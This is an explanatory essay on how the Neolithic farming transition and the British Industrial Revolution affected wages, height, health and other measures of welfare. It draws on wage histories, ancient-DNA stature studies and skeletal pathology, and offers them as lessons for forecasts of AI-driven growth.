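# Economic growth and individual welfare in the Neolithic and British industrial transitions, as evidence for AI forecasts

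## What growth figures measure and what they leave out

The Neolithic transition was the change from hunting and gathering to farming. It began in the Near East more than 11,000 years ago and reached Britain about 6,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, was the change to machine production, powered increasingly by coal. Both changes multiplied total output, but how much they benefited the people who lived through them is much less clear. Europe's early farmers may have been shorter and sicker than foragers, and British wages seem to have lagged well behind output for several decades.

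These old disputes now matter to people who forecast the effects of AI, because if AI makes output grow very fast, ordinary people could gain at once, later, or not at all. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General, says that industrialisation eventually raised average incomes, but that living standards first stagnated for many people for decades, and that AI may follow the same pattern. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) reports that real wages in Britain stayed largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, and cautions that workers are not guaranteed a share of the gains from AI.

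The best-known account of wages during British industrialisation comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. As the IMF (2025) summarised his findings, output per worker rose in the early decades while real wages stagnated, and wages climbed in line with productivity only later. Allen called the gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), a rebuttal from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that people who draw a parallel with AI have misread the history.

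The gains over the very long run are much less controversial. Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts estimates in which world output per head stayed between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 international dollars) from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy across the world rose by about 36 years. The disagreement is therefore about when the gains came and who lived long enough to benefit, and part of it arises because people measure different things.

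### An island of a hundred people

Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, warned that one can hardly infer a nation's welfare from it. An example of a small invented economy shows why.

A hypothetical island has 100 people and produces 1,000 baskets of goods a year. For simplicity, everyone, including children, counts as a worker or an owner. The 90 workers get 8 baskets each, and the 10 owners of the land and mills get 28 each. Then new machines arrive and output doubles. The population grows to 160. The 144 workers now get 7.5 baskets each, and the 16 owners get 57.5. Many of the islanders have moved to a crowded town beside a dirty river.

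| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (baskets a year) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Population | 100 | 160 |
| Output per head | 10 | 12.5 |
| Median income | 8 | 7.5 |
| Labour share | 72% | 54% |
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 40 | 37 |

Output per head is total output divided by population, and on the island it rose by a quarter. The median income is the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by income. On the island, that person is a worker, and her income fell by half a basket. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land.

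The islanders receive their pay in baskets, so we can measure it without using prices. British workers earned shillings, which historians have to divide by a measure of prices to get a real wage. They can do this in two ways. The real consumption wage is money earnings divided by the prices of what workers buy, so it measures what their pay can purchase. The real product wage is money earnings divided by the prices of what the whole economy produces. If machines make cloth cheap while bread stays expensive, and workers spend most of their pay on bread, the real product wage will rise faster than the real consumption wage. This is one reason historians of Britain argue so much about price indices.

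Only the product wage gives the labour share, through a simple identity:

labour share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

Before the machines came, each island worker produced 11.1 baskets and took home 8, or 72%. Afterwards, each produced 13.9 and took home 7.5, or 54%. Workers can take home more even when the labour share falls, if output grows enough. Had the island's output quadrupled, the same 54% would have given each of the 144 workers 15 baskets, nearly twice the original 8.

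The economist Clark Nardinelli did this kind of calculation for Britain in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*. Real income per person roughly doubled between 1760 and 1860, while the share going to the poorest 65% of people fell from about 29% to 25%, so their average income rose by more than 70%. From 1790 to 1840, income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year, or 16% in total. A fall in the poorer group's share to 86% of its starting level would have cancelled their whole gain over that period. If AI doubled output per head in a decade, the poorer group's share would have to halve within that decade to leave them no better off. That could happen, but it would be a far bigger shift than the one in Nardinelli's figures.

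### What height can show

There are no wage books or price lists from the Neolithic, so researchers rely on bones. Archaeologists can estimate a person's height from the length of the thigh bone. For industrial Britain, researchers also have heights recorded by armies and prisons.

Adult height is evidence of childhood conditions because a child grows on the energy left over from food after her body has kept itself alive, done physical work and fought infection (Steckel 2008, *Biological Measures of the Standard of Living*). Economic historians call this remainder net nutrition. A child may end up short because she ate too little, or because repeated diarrhoea or long days of hard labour left too little for growth even on a decent diet. Height can therefore reflect harms that a wage series misses. *Anthropometric History and the Measurement of Wellbeing* (Harris 2021) cites an estimate that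 coal smoke reduced adult height by 1.2 cm among British men who left the army between 1914 and the early 1920s.

Adult height reflects only the conditions people grew up in. People stop growing by their mid-twenties at the latest, so someone who first goes hungry at thirty will not be shorter as a result. Children who fall behind can also catch up if conditions improve, so a few bad years may have no effect on adult height.

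Average height can be evidence of living conditions even though genes account for about 80% of the variation in height between individuals in modern Western societies. Differences between the averages of groups generally reflect the conditions in which people grew up, according to *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020). The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with seeds. If handfuls from one mixed bag are sown in a rich plot and a poor plot, the differences in height within each plot come from genes, while the gap between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil.

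The reasoning fails if the two populations being compared differ genetically in ways that affect height. This is a modest concern for Britain between 1770 and 1860, where most people descended from the previous generation of Britons, but a serious one for Neolithic Europe, where farming arrived largely with migrants whose ancestry differed from that of the local foragers. Researchers disagree about how much ancestry affects average height. Steckel holds that well-nourished children reach about the same height whatever their ethnic heritage. Harris reviews newer work in which genes help explain why some nations are taller than others today, as well as a study of 156 countries that found only a small effect.

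Researchers can partly correct for ancestry with a polygenic score, which predicts a person's height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, a study of 5.4 million people, 12,111 variants accounted for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10–20% among everyone else. Applying such a score to a Neolithic skeleton also requires assuming that it remains accurate for people who lived seven thousand years ago.

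Even when interpreted correctly, height reflects early nutrition and health, which do not always track income. The Scots and Irish of the late eighteenth century were taller than the English, though historians have often assumed they were poorer. Harris reports one suggested reason, which is that potatoes, milk and oatmeal made a good diet for people who did not have to fight off urban disease.

Height is not a measure of happiness either. Angus Deaton and Raksha Arora, whose study Harris describes, compared the heights of more than 450,000 people with how they rated their own lives on a ten-point scale. Men of above-average height rated their lives about a seventh of a point higher than shorter men did, and the gap for women was less than a tenth of a point. Almost all of the difference disappeared once they accounted for income and education. *Gender and Height Are Associated With Life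 Satisfaction Through Psychosocial Factors* (Fors Connolly, 2025) likewise found no direct link between height and life satisfaction in a survey of 990 Swedes, only indirect links through feeling safe and being content with one's finances.

### Length of life, hours and autonomy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which a group of newborns would die if, at every age, they faced the death rates of one particular year. Deaths in infancy pull it down strongly, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose that on the old island a quarter of babies died at about age one and everyone else lived to 53, giving a life expectancy of 40. In the new town a third of babies die at age one and everyone else lives to 55, which gives 37. Life expectancy has fallen by three years, but people who survive infancy live two years longer, and a judgement about welfare should take both changes into account.

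Working hours matter because yearly income can hold steady while people work longer hours for it. If the island's workers went from 2,000 hours a year to 2,500, their hourly pay fell by a quarter, although their yearly pay fell by only 6%. Maw notes in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that historians usually think British wage rises before the 1860s were probably too small to make up even for longer hours.

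Autonomy, meaning control over one's own work and time, is even harder to measure, but people have given up a lot for it. The historian David Eltis suggested that many past populations settled for less food than they could have had because they preferred to work for themselves. He added that average height in many cases improved only when somebody forced people to work. This is a problem for using height as a measure of welfare, because a society can become taller and less free at the same time.

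Data on most aspects of well-being quickly become scarce as one goes back in time. Muehlhauser listed five aspects: physical health, economic well-being, empowerment, subjective well-being and social well-being. He found no usable long-run measure of the last two, which cover how people felt about their lives and how well they got on with one another. Conclusions about the welfare of early farmers or mill hands can therefore cover only the parts of their lives that left records.

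### Average, group and total

Asking whether a transition "made people better off" can mean any of three things, and each has a different answer for the island.

They may mean the average person. Output per head went up, so the average islander gained by that measure. But the median islander lost, and in ordinary speech people usually use "the average person" to mean someone closer to the median.

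They may mean particular groups, such as the owners, whose incomes doubled, or the workers, whose incomes fell. Losses can also be concentrated in a much smaller group. If one trade in ten had lost its livelihood and everyone else had done well, both the average and the median income might have risen even though the families in those trades were ruined.

Or they may be asking about the total, and whether it is good in itself that 60 more people are alive. Philosophers disagree about this. On the total view, an extra life worth living makes the world better even if it benefits nobody else. On the average view, it does so only if the newcomer is better off than the existing average. Even on the total view, whether the bigger island is better depends on how good a life has to be before it counts as a gain. If welfare rises in step with baskets, and a life on 5 baskets a year is only just worth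 living, then the 90 original workers each had 3 baskets above that line, or 270 in all. The 144 later workers each have 2.5, or 360 in all, so the total has risen although each worker is poorer. If the line is 7 baskets instead, the workers' total falls from 90 to 72. Evidence from bones and wage books cannot settle where the line belongs.

Population growth matters more than anything else in assessing the Neolithic transition, because farming fed far more people than foraging did. In the Malthusian model, higher income raises population until income per head returns to its old level, so the extra people may be the only lasting gain.

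### Millennia and decades

The two transitions also ran at very different speeds. The dates for farming are approximate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9500 BCE | People in the Near East begin to cultivate crops |
| 6500 BCE | Farming reaches south-eastern Europe |
| 5500 BCE | Farmers settle in central Europe |
| 4000 BCE | Farming reaches Britain and southern Scandinavia |
| 1760 CE | Conventional start of the Industrial Revolution in Britain |
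| 1820s | Sustained rise in British real wages begins, according to optimists |
| 1840s | The same rise begins, according to pessimists |
| 1860 | British income per person stands at about twice its 1760 level |

Farming took some 5,500 years, or about 220 generations, to spread from the Near East to Britain. The change could be much quicker in a single valley, since farmers sometimes moved in from elsewhere. But if farming lowered welfare at first and raised it later, the gains came long after the people who made the switch, and their great-grandchildren, had died.

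In Britain the whole sequence fits into a century. Optimists and pessimists differ by twenty years over when wages took off, which is a large part of a working life. A Lancashire boy who went to work at eight in 1790 would have been about 40 when wages began to rise by the optimists' dating, and about 60 by the pessimists'.

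## The heights of Europe's first farmers

Researchers can now check estimates of the height Europeans lost when they took up farming against ancient DNA, and the estimates have fallen a long way. Skeletal evidence had long suggested a large loss. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which the first farmers of western Europe were shorter than the foragers before them by 8 cm among women and 14 cm among men. In the eastern Mediterranean, the difference was 11 cm among women and 8 cm among men. A loss of 10 cm is almost as large as the difference between the average man and the average woman, and would suggest severe hardship in childhood.

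### From thigh bones to heights

When most of a skeleton survives, researchers can add up the skull, spine and leg bones and allow for the missing soft tissue. More often they have only a few long bones, so they rely on a formula. They take a set of complete skeletons, plot height against the length of the thigh bone (the femur), and fit a straight line:

height = a + b × femur length

Men and women have separate formulas. The slope, b, is around 2.5, so a person whose thigh bone is 1 cm longer is estimated to be about 2.5 cm taller.

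A height estimated from leg bones can easily be off by several centimetres for any one person, because some people have long legs for their height. These errors mostly cancel in a large group, but not if the whole population had longer legs, relative to the trunk, than the people whose skeletons supplied the formula. That could well have been the case in prehistoric Europe. *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* (Cox, Ruff and colleagues, 2019) reports that leg length changed more over time there than trunk length did.

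### What ancient DNA adds

Even perfect height measurements would not show why farmers were shorter, because most farmers descended from Anatolian migrants, who had children with local foragers. The resulting population had about 80% farmer ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026). *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) concludes that farmers mostly had children with one another and that few foragers took up farming. So if heights fell in a place when farming began, children there may have grown less well, or shorter people may have moved in.

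A polygenic score can help to tell these apart. To build one, geneticists start with a genome-wide association study, which searches the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people for variants that go with being taller or shorter. Each variant typically shifts height by only a millimetre or two. Cox and colleagues picked the variant with the strongest evidence and discarded its close neighbours on the chromosome, since people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and counting them all would count one effect several times. They repeated this until no variant passed a strict statistical threshold. A person's score is then a sum:

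score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ

Here g is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries, and β is the effect of one copy on height. Much of the DNA in an ancient bone has decayed, so the team filled each gap with the average for the whole dataset. This pulls all the scores towards the average and tends to hide real genetic differences.

When researchers have a bone and a genome from the same person, they can compare the height measured from the bone with the height predicted from the genome. Suppose a man stood 164 cm tall, 4 cm less than his genetic score predicts. He may have gone hungry as a boy, or he may carry variants for shortness that the score leaves out, so a single case proves little. Averages over many people are more informative. If hunger or disease held farmers back, they would be shorter on average than their scores predict. If they were short only because of their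 genes, and the score captured those genes well, their predicted heights would be low too and there would be no average shortfall.

### A shortfall of about four centimetres

Marciniak and colleagues made this comparison for 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. The table's last column gives each group's average height relative to the Neolithic group, after allowing for the groups' scores.

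| Period | Years ago | People | Women (cm) | Men (cm) | Height given score, relative to Neolithic (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 38,000–6,400 | 23 | 157.3 | 168.6 | +3.82 |
| Neolithic | 7,100–3,500 | 46 | 151.0 | 164.5 | 0 |
| Copper Age | 6,300–3,400 | 60 | 154.8 | 165.5 | +1.95 |
| Bronze Age | 4,500–2,500 | 31 | 155.6 | 167.3 | +2.70 |
| Iron Age | 2,600–2,400 | 7 | 158.2 | 165.8 | +3.27 |

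After adjustment for the scores, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier people (P = 0.040) and 2.21 cm shorter than later people (P = 0.068). The first P value means that if there were no true difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3.82 cm about 4% of the time. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the first farmers grew up hungrier or sicker than foragers had, and that conditions took thousands of years to recover. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) had described a similar pattern in 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe, with impaired growth after farming arrived and then gradual recovery over some 6,000 years.

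The estimate is given to two decimal places but is much less certain than that. The sample has only 23 foragers to represent a whole continent over 30,000 years. The spread of heights that Marciniak and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 7.5 cm, so the data fit a trivial difference about as well as a very large one. Small changes in the sample also changed the result. In their March 2021 preprint, Marciniak and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.47 cm (P = 0.016) from 160 people, including 39 from the Neolithic, compared with 46 from the Neolithic in the final version.

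The forager average also depends on which foragers are included. Eight of the 23 lived in the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of the last Ice Age, and the other 15 in the Mesolithic, the last period of foraging. Cox and colleagues put European men of the early Upper Palaeolithic at about 174 cm, and found that people of that period were 9.6 cm taller on average than those who lived from the late Upper Palaeolithic to the Neolithic. If even four of the 23 belonged to that early population, they would raise the forager average by about 1.7 cm before any allowance for their genes. Farming can't have caused this loss of height, which happened before anyone in Europe farmed. Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size finds study* (2023), a summary of research on 3,507 skeletons, dates a general decline in body size across Eurasia and north-east Africa to between 15,000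 and 10,000 years ago. Farming reached south-eastern Europe only about 8,500 years ago.

The genetic score explained only about 8% of the variation in height in this sample, a tenth of what genes as a whole account for in modern populations. Adjusting for it therefore removes only a small part of whatever genetic difference existed. The adjustment reduced the gap from about 4 cm to 3.82 cm. Foragers and farmers may have had much the same genetic height, but a score this weak would give a similar result even if they didn't.

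Marciniak and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, which added four measures of each person's overall ancestry. The gap between farmers and earlier people shrank to 2.82 cm (P = 0.12), and the gap with later people to 0.38 cm (P = 0.74). They describe this as an overcorrection, because ancestry and the score partly measure the same thing. Another reason to think so is that most farmers had Anatolian ancestry and the earlier foragers had none, so holding ancestry constant comes close to holding farming itself constant. But the first analysis corrects too little, and a sample of 167 people is too small to show where the true gaps lie between the two sets of estimates.

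### No drop in a larger sample

Cox and colleagues had already studied the question with far more people and found no fall in height. They compared DNA from 1,071 ancient individuals with height data from 1,159 skeletons, period by period. They detected no change in either genetic scores or skeletal height from the late Upper Palaeolithic through the Mesolithic to the Neolithic. People after the Neolithic were 1.8 cm taller and also had higher genetic scores.

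This comparison included 93 Mesolithic and 221 Neolithic skeletons. With a typical spread of heights, samples of that size should give the difference between the two averages to within about 1.6 cm, so a fall of 4 cm would very likely have shown up. The Mesolithic men in this comparison averaged about 164 cm, almost exactly the same as the Neolithic men in the later study. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how tall the foragers were.

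The larger study also has weaknesses. Only 12 people appear in both of its datasets, so it couldn't compare each person's height with that person's score. Cox and colleagues say that they cannot estimate how much of any change was genetic. The mix of sites could also hide a real fall in height. Mesolithic people were taller further east, by 0.2 to 0.36 cm per degree of longitude, depending on whether one unusual site is included. Two samples of foragers whose sites lay ten degrees apart on average could therefore differ by 2 to 4 cm for reasons unrelated to farming. Marciniak and colleagues did allow for latitude and longitude in a separate check, and their result held up.

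### Were the foragers genetically taller?

Estimating how much of a height gap is genetic requires knowing at least which population had the genes for greater height, and researchers have reached opposite answers. In 2017, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* scored Europe's hunter-gatherers as genetically tall, with a large drop when farming began. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues, in *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature*, got both answers by scoring western hunter-gatherers in different ways. The hunter-gatherers scored 0.9 standard deviations shorter than the early farmers with the usual estimates of each genetic variant's effect, but 0.7 standard deviations taller with effects estimated from siblings and a different method of combining the variants.

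The likely cause is what geneticists call population stratification. Suppose northern Europeans today are taller than southern Europeans only because they eat better. An association study that didn't correct for ancestry would wrongly link height to every variant that is more common in the north. If researchers then applied those results to ancient people, anyone related to today's northerners would look genetically tall.

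Comparing siblings avoids most of this. Siblings have the same ancestors and usually grow up in the same home, but each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. If the sibling with a certain variant tends to be taller, the variant (or something very near it) is probably responsible. However, there are fewer siblings to study. Cox and colleagues had about 17,000 pairs in 2019, so their sibling estimates were noisier, and they still used the ordinary study to choose which variants to include.

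If foragers were genetically taller than farmers, some of the farmers' shortfall in height was inherited rather than caused by how they lived. But if foragers were genetically shorter, the farmers should have outgrown them, so even equal heights would suggest that farming harmed children's growth.

The largest study with bones and DNA from the same people cautiously concludes that Neolithic people were "only modestly shorter" than Mesolithic people, and that the difference was at least partly genetic. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (*Current Biology*, 17 November 2025), Cox, Kaymak-Loveless and colleagues analysed the thigh bones of 659 people from across western Eurasia whose genomes other researchers had already published. Their sample was almost four times as large as that of Marciniak and colleagues. The genetic scores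 explained up to 10% of the variation in thigh-bone length. The team used association studies of East Asians as well as Europeans, which is reassuring because a bias from the contrast between northern and southern Europe should not appear in East Asian data.

The 2025 study is not independent of the 2019 study and the study of siblings' effects, which also gave results against a large decline. Samantha Cox and the geneticist Iain Mathieson worked on all three, and the samples probably overlap. But the 2025 study fixes the main defect of the 2019 one by using both a bone measurement and a genetic score for each person. It also compares farmers with Mesolithic foragers rather than with a mixed group that includes the very tall people of the Ice Age.

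### Milk and the later recovery

In the same paper's ancient sample, a variant for lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk as an adult, added 0.20 standard deviations to height, or about 1.3 cm if heights varied as much as they did in Marciniak's sample. The variant has no association with height among people alive today. A plausible explanation is that milk affected the growth of children who were short of food but makes little difference to children who have plenty. A score built from living people would give this variant no weight, although its effect on height was once larger than that of almost any other variant. The effects of other variants may also have changed, in either direction, which is a reason to be wary of applying modern scores to ancient people.

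Milk also makes the recovery in height after the Neolithic harder to interpret. In northern Europe, men averaged only 162 cm about 5,000 years ago, according to the University of Tübingen's *Stature reveals trends from 7,000 years of economic history* (2026). Herders from the steppes of eastern Europe and western Siberia then brought better dairy farming and the ability to digest milk, and people grew taller. Many geneticists think the newcomers also carried more genetic variants that increase height. The rise therefore probably reflects a mix of new genes, a better diet and less disease. It is weak evidence that the Neolithic was an unusually bad time to grow up, especially since the height gap between Neolithic and later people almost disappeared when Marciniak and colleagues adjusted for ancestry.

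### Short women in the north

An average for "Neolithic Europe" covers people with very different lives. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues compiled data on 1,535 early farmers who lived in four regions between about 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. In central Europe they studied the Linearbandkeramik, the region's first farming culture, and divided it at latitude 50° north, which passes close to Frankfurt and Prague. The northern villages were near the limit of the fertile soils these farmers preferred, and the climate there suited their crops less well.

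| Region | Ancestry from western foragers | How much longer men's thigh bones were than women's |
|---|---|---|
| North-central Europe | 1.1% | 13% |
| South-central Europe | 4.1% | 9% |
| Balkans | 5.3% | 11% |
| Mediterranean | 11.4% | 5% |

Women's thigh bones were about 2 cm shorter in the north than in the south, which corresponds to roughly 5 cm of height. Men's did not differ reliably between the two regions. The genetic scores did not differ between regions or between men and women.

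Men and women from the same villages would normally have the same average score, because brothers and sisters inherit their genes from the same parents. The match still argues against the possibility that the men had taken wives from a genetically shorter population. Something in the women's lives must then have stunted them. Hardship was common in the north, but it does not seem to explain why women in particular were short. More than half of the northern skeletons had defects in the tooth enamel that form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, compared with about a fifth in the south, but the men had as many of these defects as the women. Chemical traces in the bones also suggest that northerners ate less animal protein, though the team found no sign that the poorer diet fell mainly on women.

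Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that northern communities favoured boys, who got the food or care they needed to catch up after a period of hardship, while their sisters did not. Hardship is often thought to affect boys' growth more than girls', and the team interprets the Mediterranean data this way. Men's thigh bones there were 1.3 cm shorter than those of men in north-central Europe, while women's were about as long as those in the Balkans and south-central Europe. In the north only the women were short, which is the opposite of what hardship alone would be expected to produce, but preferential treatment of boys would explain it. The evidence for this treatment is indirect, and only 55 people in the central European comparison had both DNA and a measured thigh bone.

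Suppose that poor conditions made the women in a village 5 cm shorter but did not affect the men's height. The average loss would be 2.5 cm if there were equal numbers of each. If two-thirds of the skeletons measured were male, as in Marciniak's Neolithic sample, a simple average would put the loss at 1.7 cm. A modest average decline could therefore reflect a serious decline for half the population, or good conditions in one region and bad conditions in another. When regions differ, the result for the continent will depend on which cemeteries archaeologists have excavated.

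### What size of decline is defensible

The evidence best fits an average fall in height of one or two centimetres across Europe from the Mesolithic to the Neolithic. Zero is quite possible, 4 cm is about the most that one could reasonably argue for, and 10 cm is no longer defensible. This estimate is rough because the studies measured somewhat different things. It gives most weight to the larger samples and to comparisons with Mesolithic people. Worse living conditions could have reduced height by less than the total fall if foragers were genetically taller than farmers, or by more if they were genetically shorter. Coal smoke is thought to have reduced the height of British soldiers who grew up around 1900 by a similar amount, 1.2 cm. A loss of this size indicates real harm, but far less than a collapse in living standards.

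Some regions probably did worse. In *Fifteen thousand years of bioarchaeological data* (2026), the archaeologist Eóin Parkinson found that bodies became smaller with farming, most of all in southern Europe. Uzoigwe (2026), in a letter in reply, *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, proposes that a lack of vitamin D was partly responsible. Foragers got the vitamin from their food, farmers' diets contained much less, and the early farmers had not yet evolved the paler skin that makes more of it from weak sunlight. But sunlight is weaker in the north, so a simple shortage should have shrunk northerners most. Uzoigwe answers that smaller bodies had an evolutionary advantage in the sunny south because they have more skin for their volume. The letter contains no new measurements, but Uzoigwe points out that one could test the idea against levels of ultraviolet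 light at each site.

A smaller body is not necessarily a sign of childhood hunger, either. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, also found that early farmers were small. It suggests that they may have grown less because their energy went to fighting infections and having more children.

### Heights outside Europe

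Outside Europe, studies still usually find that heights fell when people took up farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), a review, describes such declines as widespread, with occasional cases of no change or a small rise. Most of these studies have no DNA from the skeletons, so researchers can't rule out differences in ancestry between foragers and farmers, which turned out to matter in Europe. In India, for instance, we don't know how the early foragers and farmers whose skeletons survive were related (*The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, 2016).

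In November 2026, Jörg Baten and colleagues published the study behind the Tübingen announcement. It contains the longest height series now available, covering 18,457 skeletons from 45 countries in Europe and Asia over 7,000 years. Men in south-east Asia averaged 178 cm at the start of the period and just over 160 cm by the nineteenth century. The average height of Chinese women fell from 157 cm to 148 cm. Over some 280 generations, the women's decline works out to about a third of a millimetre per generation, far too little for anyone to notice.

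Baten and colleagues found that better technology was associated with denser population but had no statistically significant link to height. They see this as support for the Malthusian model. Baten says that when Chinese farmers adopted higher-yielding rice in the eleventh century, people had more children, and each person had less food and less high-quality protein. An earlier version of the research, *The Great Divergence and Convergence of Stature in Eurasia* (Baten, Stephan and colleagues, 2025), reported that rising population density had a strong negative effect on height and that people often grew taller after epidemics. The model predicts both, since an epidemic leaves more land for each survivor.

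Anthropology.net's *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026) praises the dataset but judges the test of the Malthusian model to be weaker than the press release suggests. Caution is warranted because failing to find a significant link does not show that there is none. Some of the trends are also hard to take literally. The height of Japanese women supposedly fell by 10.7 cm per thousand years between 500 and 1900 CE, or 15 cm in all, while the change for Japanese men was not statistically significant. A shift in which women's skeletons survived, or in where archaeologists found them, seems at least as likely as such a large decline in girls' growth.

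The series also starts in 5000 BCE, long after people in China and the Near East had begun farming. For those regions, it is therefore evidence about farming societies as they became more densely populated, and much less about the generations that first gave up foraging.

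## Disease, deaths and births among early farmers

Average height probably fell by only a centimetre or two when Europeans took up farming. But a child can be ill often and still grow to a normal height, and children who die young are never counted in the adult average. Teeth and bones also show more specific signs of disease, and the ages of the dead in a cemetery give clues about how many children people had. The difficulty is to explain why early farmers' numbers grew much faster than foragers' even though the farmers seem to have been sicker.

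### Marks on teeth and bones

The enamel defects common in the northern villages of central Europe are grooves or rows of pits across a tooth. Enamel forms in layers during childhood, and illness or hunger slows or stops the cells that produce it. The body never replaces enamel, so a woman who died at fifty may still have a groove from a fever she had at three. The groove's position on the tooth shows roughly how old she was when it formed.

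Porous skull lesions are clusters of small holes in the roof of the eye sockets or the top of the skull. The usual explanation is anaemia. A child who is short of red blood cells needs more marrow to make them, and the expanding marrow thins the bone above it. A diet poor in iron can cause anaemia, but so can malaria, intestinal worms and long infections. The holes therefore don't show whether a child's anaemia came from poor diet or from disease.

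Tooth decay is mainly evidence about diet. Bacteria in the mouth turn starch and sugar into acid, which dissolves teeth, so people who live on cereals tend to have bad teeth even when they have plenty to eat. Decay also builds up with age, so a population that lives longer will have more of it.

Long-lasting infections can leave rough new bone on the shins, and tuberculosis sometimes deforms the spine. Most infections that kill small children, such as diarrhoea and pneumonia, leave no mark on the skeleton because they kill before the bone can change.

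### The case for worsening health

In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of nineteen regions, covering North America most heavily. Most contributors found more porous skull lesions, chronic infection and tooth decay among farmers than among earlier foragers, and many found that farmers died younger. Signs of heavy physical work, such as arthritis, showed no clear trend. Many scholars had thought that population grew after the Neolithic because farming made people healthier, and this book did the most to change their minds. Khan, in *Grain, disease, and innovation*, quotes a 2011 review of later research that describes the same rise in infections, bad teeth and nutritional deficiencies.

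The evidence from Europe, Asia and Africa is more mixed. Ubelaker (2000) reviewed it region by region in *Temporal Trends in Old World Patterns of Morbidity*.

| Region | Findings |
|---|---|
| South Asia | More enamel defects, porous skull lesions and tooth decay among farmers, from small samples |
| Greece and Turkey | Porous skull lesions common in the early Neolithic, then declining until Classical times |
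| Near East | More enamel defects and tooth decay in the Neolithic, but longer lives; a marked decline in health came later |
| Nubia | Little change when farming began; health worsened when farming became more intensive |
| Portugal | Less dental disease, but more deaths before age 25 |
| Western Europe as a whole | Few clear trends; more tooth decay and skull infections, less arthritis |
| Japan | Slightly more enamel defects among the Jomon, who were mostly foragers, than among farmers of 300–700 CE |

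Ubelaker concludes that health probably declined in most areas, most clearly in people's teeth. He also warns that many samples are poorly dated and that investigators defined the same lesion differently, which makes regions hard to compare.

Worse teeth are the most consistent finding but the one that matters least for welfare, although an abscess was serious in a world without dentists. The dates from Nubia and the Near East suggest that much of the harm came when people crowded together and relied heavily on a few crops, perhaps thousands of years after farming began. *Infant and childhood morbidity and mortality risks in archaeological populations* (Goodman and Armelagos, 1989) reports that infants and children were at greatest risk when societies changed how they got their food.

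### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and three colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* that such comparisons could make the healthier group look sicker. A lesion takes time to form, so anyone who has one must have survived the illness for a while. Someone without lesions may never have been ill, or may have died before any could form.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. It compares 100 children in a band of foragers with 100 in a farming village, and assumes that one serious illness is the only thing that kills children or causes lesions. The table gives two possible histories for the village.

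| | Foragers | Farmers, if well fed | Farmers, if exposed to more disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall seriously ill | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Die before a lesion forms | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| Survive with a lesion | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Never fall ill | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Skeletons with a lesion | 20% | 45% | 45% |

Once everyone in this example has died, an archaeologist will find lesions on 45% of the farmers and 20% of the foragers. Farming may have made people sicker, or more of the sick children may have survived, with lesions. The first explanation is correct if 90 of the farming village's children fell ill. The second is correct if the farmers were well fed, in which case they fell ill exactly as often as the foragers but lost 15 children instead of 40. Comparing only adults doesn't solve the problem, because 53% of the well-fed farmers who grew up would have lesions, against 33% of the foragers who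 did.

Selective mortality also distorts the evidence, because the skeletons of ten-year-olds come only from children who died at that age. If a fifth of living ten-year-olds have lesions, and those children are three times as likely as the others to die that year, about 43% of the ten-year-olds in the cemetery will have lesions. Lesion rates in two cemeteries are therefore comparable only if lesions were associated with about the same extra risk of death in both places.

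Defenders of the 1984 conclusion accept much of this but reply that the bias should affect foragers and farmers alike, and that although any one cemetery may be misleading, the average of many should still show which group was sicker. Averaging reduces random error, but it is a weaker answer to Wood's argument. If farming helped sick children survive, it would have done so in many villages, and adding more of them to the sample would not remove the bias.

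Wells and Stock (2020) give a better reply in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*. They cite a comparison in which life expectancy at birth averaged 21.6 years among hunter-gatherers, 21.2 among people who farmed small plots by simple methods and 24.9 among more intensive farmers. None of the differences was statistically significant. If farmers had more lesions and lived no longer, they were probably ill more often. This would rule out the well-fed farmers in the example, who lost far fewer children than the foragers did and so would have lived longer on average. The life expectancies are the weak point, because they have to come from cemeteries, where the bones of babies have often decayed.

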